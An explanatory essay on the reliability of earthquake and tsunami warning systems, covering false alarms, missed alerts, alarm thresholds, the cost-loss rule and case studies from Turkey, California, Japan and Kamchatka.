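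The worst known failure of the phone system was a missed alarm. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, Google's system detected it but estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Google's "Be Aware" alert is for light shaking and does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, whereas its "Take Action" alert takes over the screen and sounds a loud alarm. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, ten million people could have received the stronger alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. The system sent 469 of these alerts. About half a million people got the weaker one, which would not have woken most of them.

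Google's researchers blamed limitations of the detection algorithms. When they changed the algorithm and simulated the same earthquake, the system generated ten million "Take Action" alerts. Another phone network, the app Earthquake Network, did better on the day. It measures shaking on phones while they charge and is the subject of *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. Both networks use ordinary phone accelerometers, so Google's error evidently came from how its servers calculated magnitude from the readings. More phones would not have corrected the error, because their readings would have gone through the same calculation.

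The revised system still underestimated the Marmara earthquake of 2025. Its magnitude estimate rose from 4.8 to about 6.0, which was less than 0.2 too low, but that error confined the area for the stronger "Take Action" alerts mostly to the sea. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that about 8 million people were exposed to moderate or stronger shaking. Only about 117,000 of them were in places that could have received a "Take Action" alert, and there it would have come 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking arrived. The paper's headline figure, that 90 percent of people who experienced shaking could have had a timely alert, refers to the weaker alert, which most of the 8 million did receive.

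### Adding a different kind of sensor

Another instrument of the same kind reduces random errors. A different kind of instrument, with its own connection, can also reduce the errors that the first group shares. Take three seismic stations on one link, which together give a false detection with a probability of about 0.001. A fourth station on the link leaves that figure unchanged. Now add a much less reliable instrument, which gives a false signal 10 percent of the time but has a separate link, and require it to agree. The probability of a false alarm falls to

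0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

so even a poor instrument cuts false alarms tenfold if its faults are unrelated to those of the others. Missile warning relies on the same principle when it checks satellite detections against radar.

Requiring an extra instrument to agree causes more missed alarms. If that instrument misses one real earthquake in five, the rule will suppress the alerts for those earthquakes. The instrument therefore has to be sensitive enough to detect the relevant earthquakes, which limits what ShakeAlert can do with its own second kind of sensor.

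ShakeAlert receives data from about 950 satellite-positioning stations at any given time. They measure how far the ground has moved, and their data travels separately from the seismic data. During the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in California in July 2019, seismic data reached ShakeAlert late. The satellite positions had no unusual delays and allowed an accurate magnitude estimate almost in real time, but ShakeAlert was not yet using them. These stations are not fully independent of one another either, because all their positions come from a single processing centre at Central Washington University.

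The current software uses satellite data only to track the growth of very large earthquakes. According to McGuire and colleagues, it includes the satellite estimate only if the system has already estimated a magnitude of at least 6.0 and the satellite data implies at least 7.0. The false Nevada earthquake, at magnitude 5.9, fell just short of the first condition. A higher magnitude would have made no difference, because the software ignores low satellite estimates and so cannot use them to cancel a seismic detection. Letting satellite data cancel a detection would also be risky at that size, because a magnitude 5.9 earthquake may move the ground only a few centimetres, which is hard to distinguish from noise in real-time positions.

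Fibre-optic cables may become a more sensitive alternative. Tiny imperfections in the glass scatter light back along the cable, and the pattern changes when the ground stretches the cable. USGS scientists tested one between Arcata and Eureka in northern California. *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the method identified earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 and above with about 79 percent precision from four seconds of data, against 30 percent for ShakeAlert. Precision here presumably means the share of earthquakes classed as magnitude 5.4 or above that were actually that large, so the 30 percent is consistent with ShakeAlert rarely reporting earthquakes that did not happen. A cable's many measurements all come through the same equipment, so they should not be counted as independent.

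Phones could provide a check on seismometers in populated areas. Many of the phones that displayed the Nevada alert contained accelerometers, and Google has extended phone-based detection to all 50 states as a supplement to official systems. If the earthquake had been real, its P-wave would have reached Reno in about 7 seconds. Its S-wave would have taken more than 50 seconds to reach Sacramento, judging by ShakeAlert's forecast times for nearer cities. ShakeAlert could therefore, in principle, alert Carson City at once and wait for phones in Reno to register shaking before it alerted Sacramento. This rule would need an exception for thinly populated areas, where a lack of signals may only mean a lack of phones.

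## Where to set the alarm threshold

Requiring more stations, or a second kind of instrument, makes false alarms rarer and missed alarms more common. No setting removes both, so whoever runs or uses a warning system has to decide how strong the evidence must be before acting on it. That depends on how much harm or disruption the action would cause and how much harm it could prevent. Both differ greatly between a person who ducks under a desk and a nuclear plant that shuts down its reactor.

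### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an action costs C and, if the event happens, prevents a loss L. Let p be the probability of the event, given all the evidence so far. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L if the event happens and nothing otherwise, which averages p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or

p > C / L

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer whose presses jam in strong shaking. A jam causes $1,000 of damage, and stopping the presses in time costs $200 in lost work. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 0.2, so the printer should stop the presses whenever the chance of strong shaking is above 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent the printer breaks even, because five stops cost $1,000 and, on average, four are needless and one prevents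 $1,000 of damage.

The rule assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. If only half the alerts reach the printer in time, stopping the presses prevents half the loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 40 percent. The rule also treats one large loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total, which is wrong for a firm that a single large loss would bankrupt. Finally, the rule requires a probability, which a downstream user normally has to estimate from how often similar messages were right in the past.

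The rule doesn't include the option of waiting for more data, which would often be the best choice for a trading agent. It also treats C as the full cost of a false alarm, so it leaves out any effect on how people respond to the next alert.

For a public alert, C is the total cost to everyone who receives it. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion, or about $11.50 an hour. At that rate, an earthquake alert that takes a minute from each of a million people costs about $190,000.

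### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

Suppose a dangerous event is present in 1 of every 10,000 time windows. A detector catches 99 percent of these events and triggers falsely in 0.1 percent of the empty windows. Over a million windows, it produces roughly these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Event (100 windows)** | 99 | 1 |
| **No event (999,900 windows)** | 1,000 | 998,900 |

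Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms are right, or about 9 percent. The detector errs in only about one window in a thousand, but there are 9,999 empty windows for every one that contains an event. In symbols, if b is the base rate, d the share of events that the detector catches and f the share of empty windows in which it triggers, then

P(event, given an alarm) = b d / (b d + (1 − b) f)

The cost-loss rule justifies acting on such an alarm if the action would prevent a loss more than about 11 times its cost. Getting under a desk easily qualifies. Slowing a train probably does too, since a short delay does far less harm than a derailment. The printer should keep printing, because stopping is justified only at a probability of at least 20 percent. An emergency reactor shutdown costs more than $250 million, according to Minson, Baltay and colleagues, so it would have to prevent a loss of at least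 about $2.8 billion.

Catching every event would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 9 to 9.1 percent. Cutting false triggers tenfold would raise it to about 50 percent. Requiring a second detector of the same quality to agree would raise it to 99 percent if the two detectors' errors were independent, but the pair would miss 2 percent of events instead of 1.

An alarm's reliability also changes with the base rate. If the base rate rises to 1 in 100, as it might during a burst of aftershocks, the original detector's alarms are right 91 percent of the time. This holds only if the detector works as well as before, and in 2011 Japan's did not. Earthquakes were much more common than usual after the great Tohoku earthquake that March, but the software repeatedly merged separate earthquakes that happened at almost the same time and overestimated the shaking. The Japan Meteorological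 Agency counts a public warning as false if no station then records intensity 4 or more. By that standard, about 44 of its 108 warnings in fiscal years 2010 and 2011 were false, compared with about 16 of 190 in the other years up to March 2024.

### Speed against accuracy

A warning system can usually improve its estimate by waiting, but waiting leaves less time to act. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) studies an idealised system whose only delays were the time it took for the earthquake to grow and for strong shaking to arrive. Users who acted on a forecast of weak shaking got longer and more dependable warnings, while those who waited for a forecast of strong shaking were less likely to be warned in time.

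If a growing rupture follows the relation between magnitude and duration that Japan uses for its single-station cap, an earthquake that will end at magnitude 7.5 reaches 5.5 after about 3 seconds and 6.5 after about 9. The S-waves reach a town 60 km away after about 15 seconds, so an alarm threshold of 5.5 gives people there 12 seconds and a threshold of 6.5 gives them 6. According to McGuire and colleagues, transmitting the data and delivering the alert typically takes about 5 of those seconds, and people need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop, cover and hold on. The lower threshold leaves them 7 seconds, which may be just enough, while the higher one leaves 1 second.

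Alerting early often leads to needless action, because most earthquakes that reach magnitude 5.5 grow little further. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so only about one in ten that reach 5.5 also reaches 6.5. A person who wants protection from the larger ones and acts at 5.5 will take cover needlessly about nine times out of ten.

Even if a warning system had the final magnitude at once, it would make many mistakes. In their 2019 paper, Minson, Baltay and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes and an imaginary system that had perfect information about each earthquake's size and extent, and about the average shaking such an earthquake causes at a given distance. Actual shaking at any one site varies around that average, typically by a factor of two. The simulated user suffers damage when the ground acceleration exceeds 20 percent of gravity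 (g), which corresponds to very strong shaking.

The table gives their results for four thresholds. Its last two columns give the net saving, as a share of preventable losses, for a user whose possible loss is 5 times the cost of acting, like the printer, and for one whose loss is 100 times the cost. The paper's formula for this can be written as

saving = (share of damaging earthquakes caught) × (1 − C / (L × share of alerts that are right))

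| Act when the chance of damage exceeds | Average shaking expected | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving if L = 5C | Saving if L = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% of g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% of g | 28% | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| 10% | 8.2% of g | 73% | 70% | 24% | 71% |
| 5% | 6.4% of g | about 84% | 79% | about 4% | 80% |

Acting only when the forecast reaches the level that causes damage (the 50 percent row) misses 72 percent of damaging earthquakes. A user with a lot to lose does far better by acting at 5 percent, although nearly four in five alerts are then false. The cost-loss rule would set that user's threshold even lower, at 1 percent. The printer does best somewhere between 10 and 50 percent, which fits the rule's threshold of 20 percent. Following the alerts costs more than it saves once the share of correct alerts falls below C/L.

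The misses are so common because small earthquakes are so common. Only 0.051 percent of the simulated earthquakes were expected to shake the user's site at more than 20 percent of g. Only a tiny fraction of the rest did so unexpectedly, but there were millions of small earthquakes, so these misses outnumbered the large earthquakes. Japan's record fits this explanation. In the year to March 2024, the Japan Meteorological Agency missed three earthquakes that reached intensity 5-lower, its threshold for a public warning, and all three had magnitudes between 4.3 and 4.6. One of them, a magnitude 4.3 earthquake on 6 January 2024, produced intensity 6-lower at a single station, two steps above the warning threshold, when the system had forecast intensity 4.

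According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, the 2019 finding means that, over a decade, a system with an excellent chance of warning about two damaging earthquakes would also give about four false warnings. Minson called this "a small price to pay" where the benefit is large. In Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, she said that the choice of threshold depends on "your relative risk appetite".

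### An alert that fell from 7.7 to 3.7

On 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin, in Sichuan, China, at 8:26 in the morning. Five seconds later the Institute of Care-life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, issued an alert for magnitude 7.7, which overstated the earthquake's energy by a factor of about 30,000. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the institute's estimate fell to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh, rose to 4.1 at the eighth, and settled at 3.9. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) reported that the institute apologised and promised to investigate.

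Waiting two more seconds would have helped, but raising the threshold would not, since a magnitude of 7.7 would exceed almost any threshold that a public system could sensibly use. The S-waves had travelled about 20 km by the fifth second and about 28 km by the seventh. Ignoring depth and delivery time, a two-second wait in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake would have left people between those distances without a warning and given everyone farther away two seconds less. ShakeAlert's five-second pause avoids most of that loss because it delays only the more distant alerts.

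The institute said that some error is inevitable when software estimates an earthquake's magnitude before the earthquake has ended, which is true of errors much smaller than the 3.0 at Yibin. McGuire and colleagues describe first estimates of 6.0 for a magnitude 5.1 earthquake near Ojai, California, in August 2023 and 5.8 for a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near El Centro in February 2024, which were errors of 0.9 and 1.0. A bad reading or a processing error therefore seems a more likely cause at Yibin than ordinary uncertainty, but the institute gave no cause when it apologised. ShakeAlert now caps estimates from its EPIC program at about 7.5, down from 10 in an earlier version, because EPIC uses only the first four or five seconds of P-waves from each station.

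### Thresholds for machines and for the public

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issues two kinds of earthquake alert from the same system. It issues a forecast when any one station records at least 100 gal (Japan Meteorological Agency, 2016), or when it expects intensity 3 or more or estimates a magnitude of at least 3.5. Factories use these forecasts to control machines. The public warning requires detections at two stations and an expected intensity of at least 5-lower, where noticeable damage begins. JMA then sends the warning to every area where it expects intensity 4 or more, because its intensity estimates can be a step too low and may soon rise. Since 2023, an expectation of strong long-period shaking, the slow kind that sways tall buildings, can also trigger a warning.

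Between October 2007 and March 2024, JMA issued 17,485 forecasts and 298 public warnings, or about 59 forecasts for every warning. Sixty of the warnings were false. JMA also failed to warn of 92 of the 257 earthquakes that reached intensity 5-lower.

Machines therefore act on the less reliable alert. After the Futtsu error of August 2016, the Japan Meteorological Agency reminded the companies that distribute its forecasts that lightning or similar faults at a single station could cause false ones. It recommended that services for the general public use only forecasts based on several stations, but it left single-station forecasts available to users who prioritize speed and know the risk. The cost-loss rule supports this division. A factory owner can work out C and L for a particular machine and choose a threshold to match, while a public warning applies one threshold to millions of people,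 many of whom did not choose it.

Waiting for a second station can also lead to a missed warning. At 8:35 p.m. on 1 January 2024, during the aftershocks of the large Noto earthquake, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake produced intensity 5-lower at one station. The software that locates earthquakes had not separated it from the others. The backup method, which needs no location, requires more than one instrument above its limit and found only one, so JMA issued neither a warning nor a forecast. NERV, a Japanese alert app, applies a stricter standard than JMA's guideline and tells users that its notifications may arrive too late in a major earthquake.

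ShakeAlert sets minimum levels for each way of delivering an alert. The table uses the Modified Mercalli scale of intensity, which differs from Japan's.

| Alert | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected shaking |
|---|---|---|
| MyShake app | 4.5 | III, weak |
| Android "Be Aware", silent | 4.5 | III, weak |
| Android "Take Action", loud | 4.5 | V, moderate |
| Federal wireless alert, loud | 5.0 | IV, light |

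A silent notification barely disturbs its recipient, so a low threshold makes sense for it. Tsunami centres also match the level of an alert to the expected danger, but they have time to revise the alert.

MyShake's low alert threshold gives people near the epicentre more time, but it necessarily also alerts people who will not notice the earthquake. When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Redwood Valley, California, on 24 June 2026, most people in the San Francisco Bay Area felt nothing. *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (Russell, 2026) reports a USGS scientist's estimate that well over a million people had received alerts. He called the result a success. Residents may object more to a missed alert than to an unnecessary one. Los Angeles had set its own app to magnitude 5.0 or light shaking, and it lowered the levels to 4.5 and weak shaking after complaints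 that the app had not sounded for the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes.

A small error can determine whether an alert goes out when an estimate is close to a fixed threshold. ShakeAlert first estimated the magnitude of an earthquake near Malibu at exactly 5.0, which triggered a loud wireless alert, and soon revised it to 4.7, which would not have triggered one. A California official told LAist that the state wanted alerts only for "consequential" earthquakes.

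ShakeAlert could probably avoid many such alerts by raising its minimum magnitude. McGuire and colleagues found that a minimum of about 5.5 would not worsen warnings in large earthquakes, because those pass 5.5 quickly. Raising the minimum intensity would do more harm. Warning times are much shorter with a threshold of V than with IV, because each place is alerted only once the estimated magnitude is large enough to forecast that intensity there. *How low should we alert*, a USGS study, likewise recommends alerting at a lower intensity than the one users want protection from, and calls the extra alerts "precautionary".

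ShakeAlert's developers use two measures to keep a new version from simply alerting more people. One is the share of places with strong shaking that would get at least 10 seconds of warning. The other is the share of wireless alerts that would arrive before light or moderate shaking, which falls if many alerts go to places such shaking never reaches. A new version has to improve the first measure in some important category without making the second much worse.

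### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Many forecasters fear that people who receive too many false alarms will ignore a real one. Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false alarm rates. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. False alarms and warning lead time affected casualties about equally, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

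Data on deaths and injuries cover the outcomes that matter most, but they don't show what people did after a warning. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways that the statistics missed. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they did, within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, and compared the answers with each county's false alarm record over three years. Each 10-percentage-point increase in a county's false alarm rate reduced the odds that someone took any protective action by about 18 percent, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

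This support is weaker than it looks, because people's own estimates of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of their counties had false-alarm ratios above 50 percent. If people did not notice the false alarms, it is hard to see how those alarms changed their behaviour. The response rate was 11 percent, and 31 percent of the sample was over 65, compared with 13 percent in the counties. The sample covered only 17 counties, so the result rests on at most 17 different false-alarm ratios, however many people answered. The researchers urged "significant caution".

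Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. Respondents guessed on average that 39 percent of warnings were false, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Fifty-eight percent said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen next time, and 38 percent said they would second-guess the next warning. Many people agreed with both kinds of statement, and their survey answers may differ from what they do during a real warning.

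The two studies disagree by more than a small sample would explain. Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that the odds of acting would be about 86 percent lower in a county where every warning was a false alarm than in one with no false alarms. The 95 percent confidence interval implied by Lim and colleagues' first two surveys runs from a 25 percent fall to a fourfold rise, which excludes a fall that large. One possible reason for the disagreement is that false alarms were so common in the south-eastern counties, at 87 percent on average, that people there had already got used to them.

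Research on other hazards mostly favours the sceptics. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found little or no effect, and Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. They also cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. A forecaster who raises the threshold to protect public trust may therefore lose some of it through extra misses.

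American tornado forecasters have raised their alarm threshold. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons, who defended the change, told the newspaper that forecasting skill had stayed the same and only the threshold had changed.

There is much less evidence on earthquake alerts. McGuire and colleagues write that the effects of too many alerts are "not yet well understood", and Minson, Baltay and colleagues suggest that needless alerts might serve as drills. The tornado findings may not apply to earthquakes, because taking cover from an earthquake takes seconds, while a tornado warning can keep a family in the basement for much longer. Research on floods is under way in Japan, where *False alarms in flood warnings* (Kotani, Watanabe and colleagues,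 2026) examines how false alarms affect evacuation in Kyushu.

The cost-loss rule can include lost trust even while its size is uncertain. Let F be the future harm that one false alarm does by making people less likely to respond. Acting then costs C plus, with probability 1 − p, the extra harm F, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

If an action costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold without F is 1 percent. An F of 5 raises it to 5.7 percent, so the 9 percent alarm still justifies acting. Ignoring that alarm becomes the better policy only when F reaches about nine times the cost of the action. F is close to zero for automatic equipment such as a valve or a train brake, which doesn't lose trust in alarms, unless its operator gets tired of the stoppages and disconnects it. F can be larger for an AI agent whose owner has to approve each action and gradually stops checking.

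## Tsunami warnings: acting first and correcting later

The cost-loss rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, but a tsunami centre can warn people based on the earthquake alone while it waits for measurements of the wave.

### Why the first warning cannot wait for a wave

The Japan Meteorological Agency has simulated tsunamis from earthquakes of many sizes in many places and stored the results. After a large earthquake, its software estimates the location and magnitude, finds the closest stored cases and takes a wave height from them for each of 66 stretches of coast. According to the agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the warning goes out about three minutes after the earthquake, because a tsunami from a nearby fault can reach land within a few minutes. First warnings use only seismometers, so before the agency began replacing old wave gauges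 at 18 sites in October 2025, it announced that the work would not delay or change them.

The US National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska has five minutes to decide whether to issue a warning. Its warning coordinator, Dave Snider, said in *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* (Owen, 2025) that scientists may need another 15 minutes to find out how the fault moved. The type of movement matters because a thrust fault pushes the seabed up and lifts the water above it, while the two sides of a strike-slip fault slide past each other horizontally and usually move little water.

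The first measurement of the wave often comes from a pressure sensor on the deep seabed, which registers the extra weight of water as the tsunami passes over. The wave is still low there. It grows as the water gets shallower, roughly according to

coastal height = deep-water height × (H / h)^¼

where H is the depth at the sensor and h the depth near the coast. A wave of 0.9 metres in 5,000 metres of water would therefore reach about 4.3 metres in 10 metres of water, if it lost nothing by spreading out on the way.

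Forecasters use the sensor's reading to scale a precomputed forecast up or down. NOAA's *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024* explains that such a forecast is ready almost immediately but assumes a preset kind of fault movement. A model of the actual movement takes much longer and is harder to adjust to readings from the sea. Coastal tide gauges then measure the waves that arrive. US centres cancel a warning when sea-level data confirm that no destructive tsunami will reach the area, or when the waves have subsided to a harmless level, according to the notice in Sierra Daily News' *Tsunami Alert Cancelled After Major Earthquake Near Eureka California* (2024).

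### The underestimate of March 2011

The Tohoku earthquake began at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Three minutes later the Japan Meteorological Agency estimated its magnitude at 7.9 and issued a tsunami warning, forecasting heights of 6 metres for Miyagi Prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. The final magnitude was 9.0, about 45 times as much energy as the first estimate implied.

JMA attributes the error to its fast magnitude scale, not the readings. The scale uses waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Above magnitude 8, a larger earthquake produces stronger waves at longer periods, but the waves the scale uses hardly change, so a 9.0 looks much like an 8.0. JMA had applied a formula outside its valid range, as commercial providers did when they calculated intensities for a source 360 km deep.

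The estimate of 7.9 also looked right to the agency, which accepted it because research had led it to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. A plausibility check based on past expectations could not have caught this error, and the scale can barely register anything larger, so its estimate would have matched those expectations in any case.

The first correction should have come from moment magnitude, which normally takes about 15 minutes but remains accurate for the largest earthquakes. But the shaking had exceeded the range of most of Japan's broadband seismometers, so JMA could not calculate it in time. At about 15:10 a GPS buoy 10 km off Kamaishi, in Iwate, recorded a rapid rise in sea level. At 15:14 JMA raised its forecasts to 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima and more than 10 metres for Miyagi. At 15:30 it raised them to more than 10 metres for the whole coast from Iwate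 to Chiba. Pressure gauges farther out to sea could have provided earlier evidence, but JMA did not yet have a procedure for using them.

The waves damaged or cut off many coastal gauges. Before that, the gauge at Soma in Fukushima had recorded at least 9.3 metres and the one at Miyako in Iwate at least 8.5. About 20,000 people died or went missing.

No one knows how many of them the low forecasts affected. JMA wrote that some people may have thought the waves would not top the seawalls, which "possibly contributed to delays in evacuation". It also suspects that its correct reports of the first waves misled people. Gauges measured some of these waves at only 0.2 metres, and people may have concluded that the tsunami was small. The upgraded warnings may not have reached everyone either, because an earthquake can cut the power before a second warning arrives.

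### Assuming the worst

People lose some hours if a first tsunami warning is too high, but they may be in danger if it is too low and the correction doesn't reach them. The Japan Meteorological Agency therefore changed its first warnings in March 2013, and it now checks within minutes whether its fast magnitude estimate might be too low. One check measures how far strong shaking extends, which was about 700 km in the 2011 earthquake but only about 300 km in a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in 2003. Another calculates magnitude directly from ground displacement, and it gives 8.8 within 140 seconds when run on the 2011 data.

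If JMA may have underestimated an earthquake's magnitude, it bases the warning on the largest fault it expects in the area, or on a preset maximum magnitude, instead of its own estimate. It then describes the tsunami in words, because a height in metres would suggest more precision than the estimate has. JMA gives heights after about 15 minutes, and to meet that schedule it has installed 80 seismometers that can record a great earthquake without going off scale.

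| Alert | Forecast height | Height announced | Word used when the magnitude is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Tsunami Warning | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Huge |
| Major Tsunami Warning | 5 to 10 m | 10 m | Huge |
| Major Tsunami Warning | 3 to 5 m | 5 m | Huge |
| Tsunami Warning | 1 to 3 m | 3 m | High |
| Tsunami Advisory | 0.2 to 1 m | 1 m | None |

The height announced in a warning is the top of a range, so "3 m" can stand for a forecast of 1.1 metres. The three-metre warning in April 2026, which was followed by an 80-centimetre wave, was one range too high, a smaller error than the two figures suggest. A program that reads these warnings needs to account for this, and it needs a rule for warnings that give the height as a word instead of a number.

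JMA also stopped publishing small measurements during a Major Tsunami Warning. It now reports a coastal wave of 1 metre or less only as "Currently Observing". This withholds accurate data from people who could interpret it properly, to protect those who might go home too early.

### Cape Mendocino, December 2024

The Cape Mendocino earthquake struck at 10:44 a.m. on 5 December. At 10:49, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2024), a warning for the coast from near Santa Cruz to southern Oregon. The message gave a magnitude of 7.3, based on a "rapid preliminary assessment", and listed no wave observations. It forecast arrival times of 11:10 at Fort Bragg and 12:10 in San Francisco.

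At 11:24 the National Tsunami Warning Center lowered the magnitude to 7.0 in its *Public Tsunami Message Number 2* (2024) but kept the warning. A gauge at Arena Cove measured a wave of 9 centimetres at 11:46, according to The Independent. Aylward, a Weather Service official, told Lost Coast Outpost that this was small enough for the centre to cancel the warning, which it did at 11:54. No gauge recorded more than 10 centimetres, and the signal at the nearest deep-sea sensor was barely distinguishable from noise.

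By then nearly 5 million people had received the warning. The San Francisco Zoo and schools in Pacifica and Arcata had evacuated, and trains had stopped running through the tunnel under San Francisco Bay. Berkeley Science Review's *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025) describes children from a daycare centre evacuating to the roof of a parking lot, and concludes that the warning "should not have been sent".

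The earthquake broke a strike-slip fault, which supports that view. But the centre could not be sure of this at 10:49. Harold Tobin, a seismologist at the University of Washington, also told Owen that such faults cannot be discounted completely. In 2018 a magnitude 7.5 strike-slip earthquake at Palu, Indonesia, set off underwater landslides and a disastrous tsunami. If the centre had waited 20 minutes after the earthquake to identify the type of fault, Fort Bragg would have had about 6 minutes of warning instead of 21.

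The case for an immediate warning is weaker for San Francisco, which had 81 minutes. The centre might have used a lower alert level there at first, then decided whether to issue a warning once it knew how the fault had moved, with about an hour left. Jackie Caplan-Auerbach, a seismologist at Western Washington University, points out that such a crowded area needs time to evacuate, so an hour might not be enough. Better targeting would not reduce the time for evacuation. Phone alerts followed weather forecast zones, so they also reached people too far inland for any tsunami to threaten. An advisory panel's review for NOAA (2026) recommends a more consistent and targeted response to future warnings.

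### Kamchatka, July 2025

The earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula began at 23:24 UTC on 29 July 2025, which was 8:24 the next morning in Japan. Estimates of its magnitude rose for more than an hour. *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*, a Russian timeline of the event, gives a first estimate of 7.0 after about six minutes. Within about 12 minutes, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) and the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii both estimated 8.0. JMA raised its estimate to 8.7 after 84 minutes, in the second of the messages to other countries that began with its *Tsunami Bulletin Number 001* (2025). The final magnitude was 8.8, according to WMO's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific*.

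The Russian estimate understated the energy by a factor of about 500, but the warning threshold was low enough that the estimate still triggered a warning, and the error caused no delay. Stations near the source began to register waves 32 minutes later, and the first were 3 to 4 metres high.

In Japan the low estimate did affect the first alert. JMA issued an advisory at 8:37 for waves of up to 1 metre, according to AFP's *Japan warns of tsunami waves up to 1m after quake* (2025). It raised this to a warning for waves of up to 3 metres at 9:40, according to Xinhua's *Japan issues tsunami warning after major quake off Kamchatka* (2025). The first wave reached Nemuro, in Hokkaido, 37 minutes later, at 10:17.

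The waves in Japan then grew for hours. The highest reading by 12:30 was 0.5 metres, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年７月30日08時25分頃のカムチャツカ半島付近の地震について（第２報）* (2025), and the agency urged evacuees to stay where they were. A 1.3-metre wave reached Kuji at 13:52. The agency's *令和７年７月30日08時25分頃のカムチャツカ半島付近の地震について（第４報）* (2025) lists Sendai's highest wave, 0.9 metres, at 23:20, almost 12 hours after its first. Anyone who had taken the first readings as proof of a false alarm could have been back on the shore when the largest waves arrived. Kuji's wave was within the warning's range of 1 to 3 metres, while the other main stations recorded waves in the advisory class.

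Hawaii had nearly six hours before the first wave arrived. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's (2025) first message to the state was a watch, which alerts officials while scientists investigate the threat. The centre promised updates at least hourly. A deep-sea sensor then registered a 0.9-metre wave, which confirmed a major tsunami, and the centre issued a warning for Hawaii 78 minutes after the earthquake, according to its director, McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a US TWC*. Guam and American Samoa received only advisories.

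The highest wave in Hawaii was 5.7 feet (1.7 metres), at Kahului, according to Maui Now (2025). US centres issue warnings for waves of 3 feet or more, so the warning was correct. The centre lowered it to an advisory at 10:38 p.m. (Hawaii Tourism Authority, *Tsunami Update #2*, 2025) and ended the advisory at 8:58 the next morning.

### The cost of evacuating

Japanese authorities ordered more than 1.9 million people to evacuate, according to *Tsunami Warning Across Japan... Kamchatka 8.7 Earthquake, 1.9 Million Evacuated 'High Alert'* (Kim, 2025). If everyone had obeyed, each hour of evacuation would have cost about $22 million, at the $11.50 per person per hour implied by the tornado estimate.

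People can also die while evacuating. Bernama's *Japan Cleared Of All Tsunami Advisories After Quake Off Russia Coast* (2025) reports that a woman in her 50s died while trying to evacuate in Mie Prefecture, ten people were injured, and eleven evacuees went to hospital after falling ill in the summer heat. The smallest wave on JMA's list of main readings the next morning was 0.6 metres, and the list included no station in Mie, so the waves there were probably smaller.

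This danger is central to a dispute over American alert levels. US centres issue an advisory when they expect strong currents and waves of 1 to 3 feet, which mainly threaten people in or near the water. Only a warning activates sirens and sends emergency alerts to phones. In 2021 the National Weather Service decided to drop the word "advisory" from all its alerts because many people misunderstood it. The Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) argues that removing the advisory level would cause mass evacuations, in which people could die, for waves that never flood the land. It adds that people might then take real warnings less seriously. The casualties in Japan support the first argument, but the tornado research gives only mixed support to the second.

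### How to issue a warning that may be wrong

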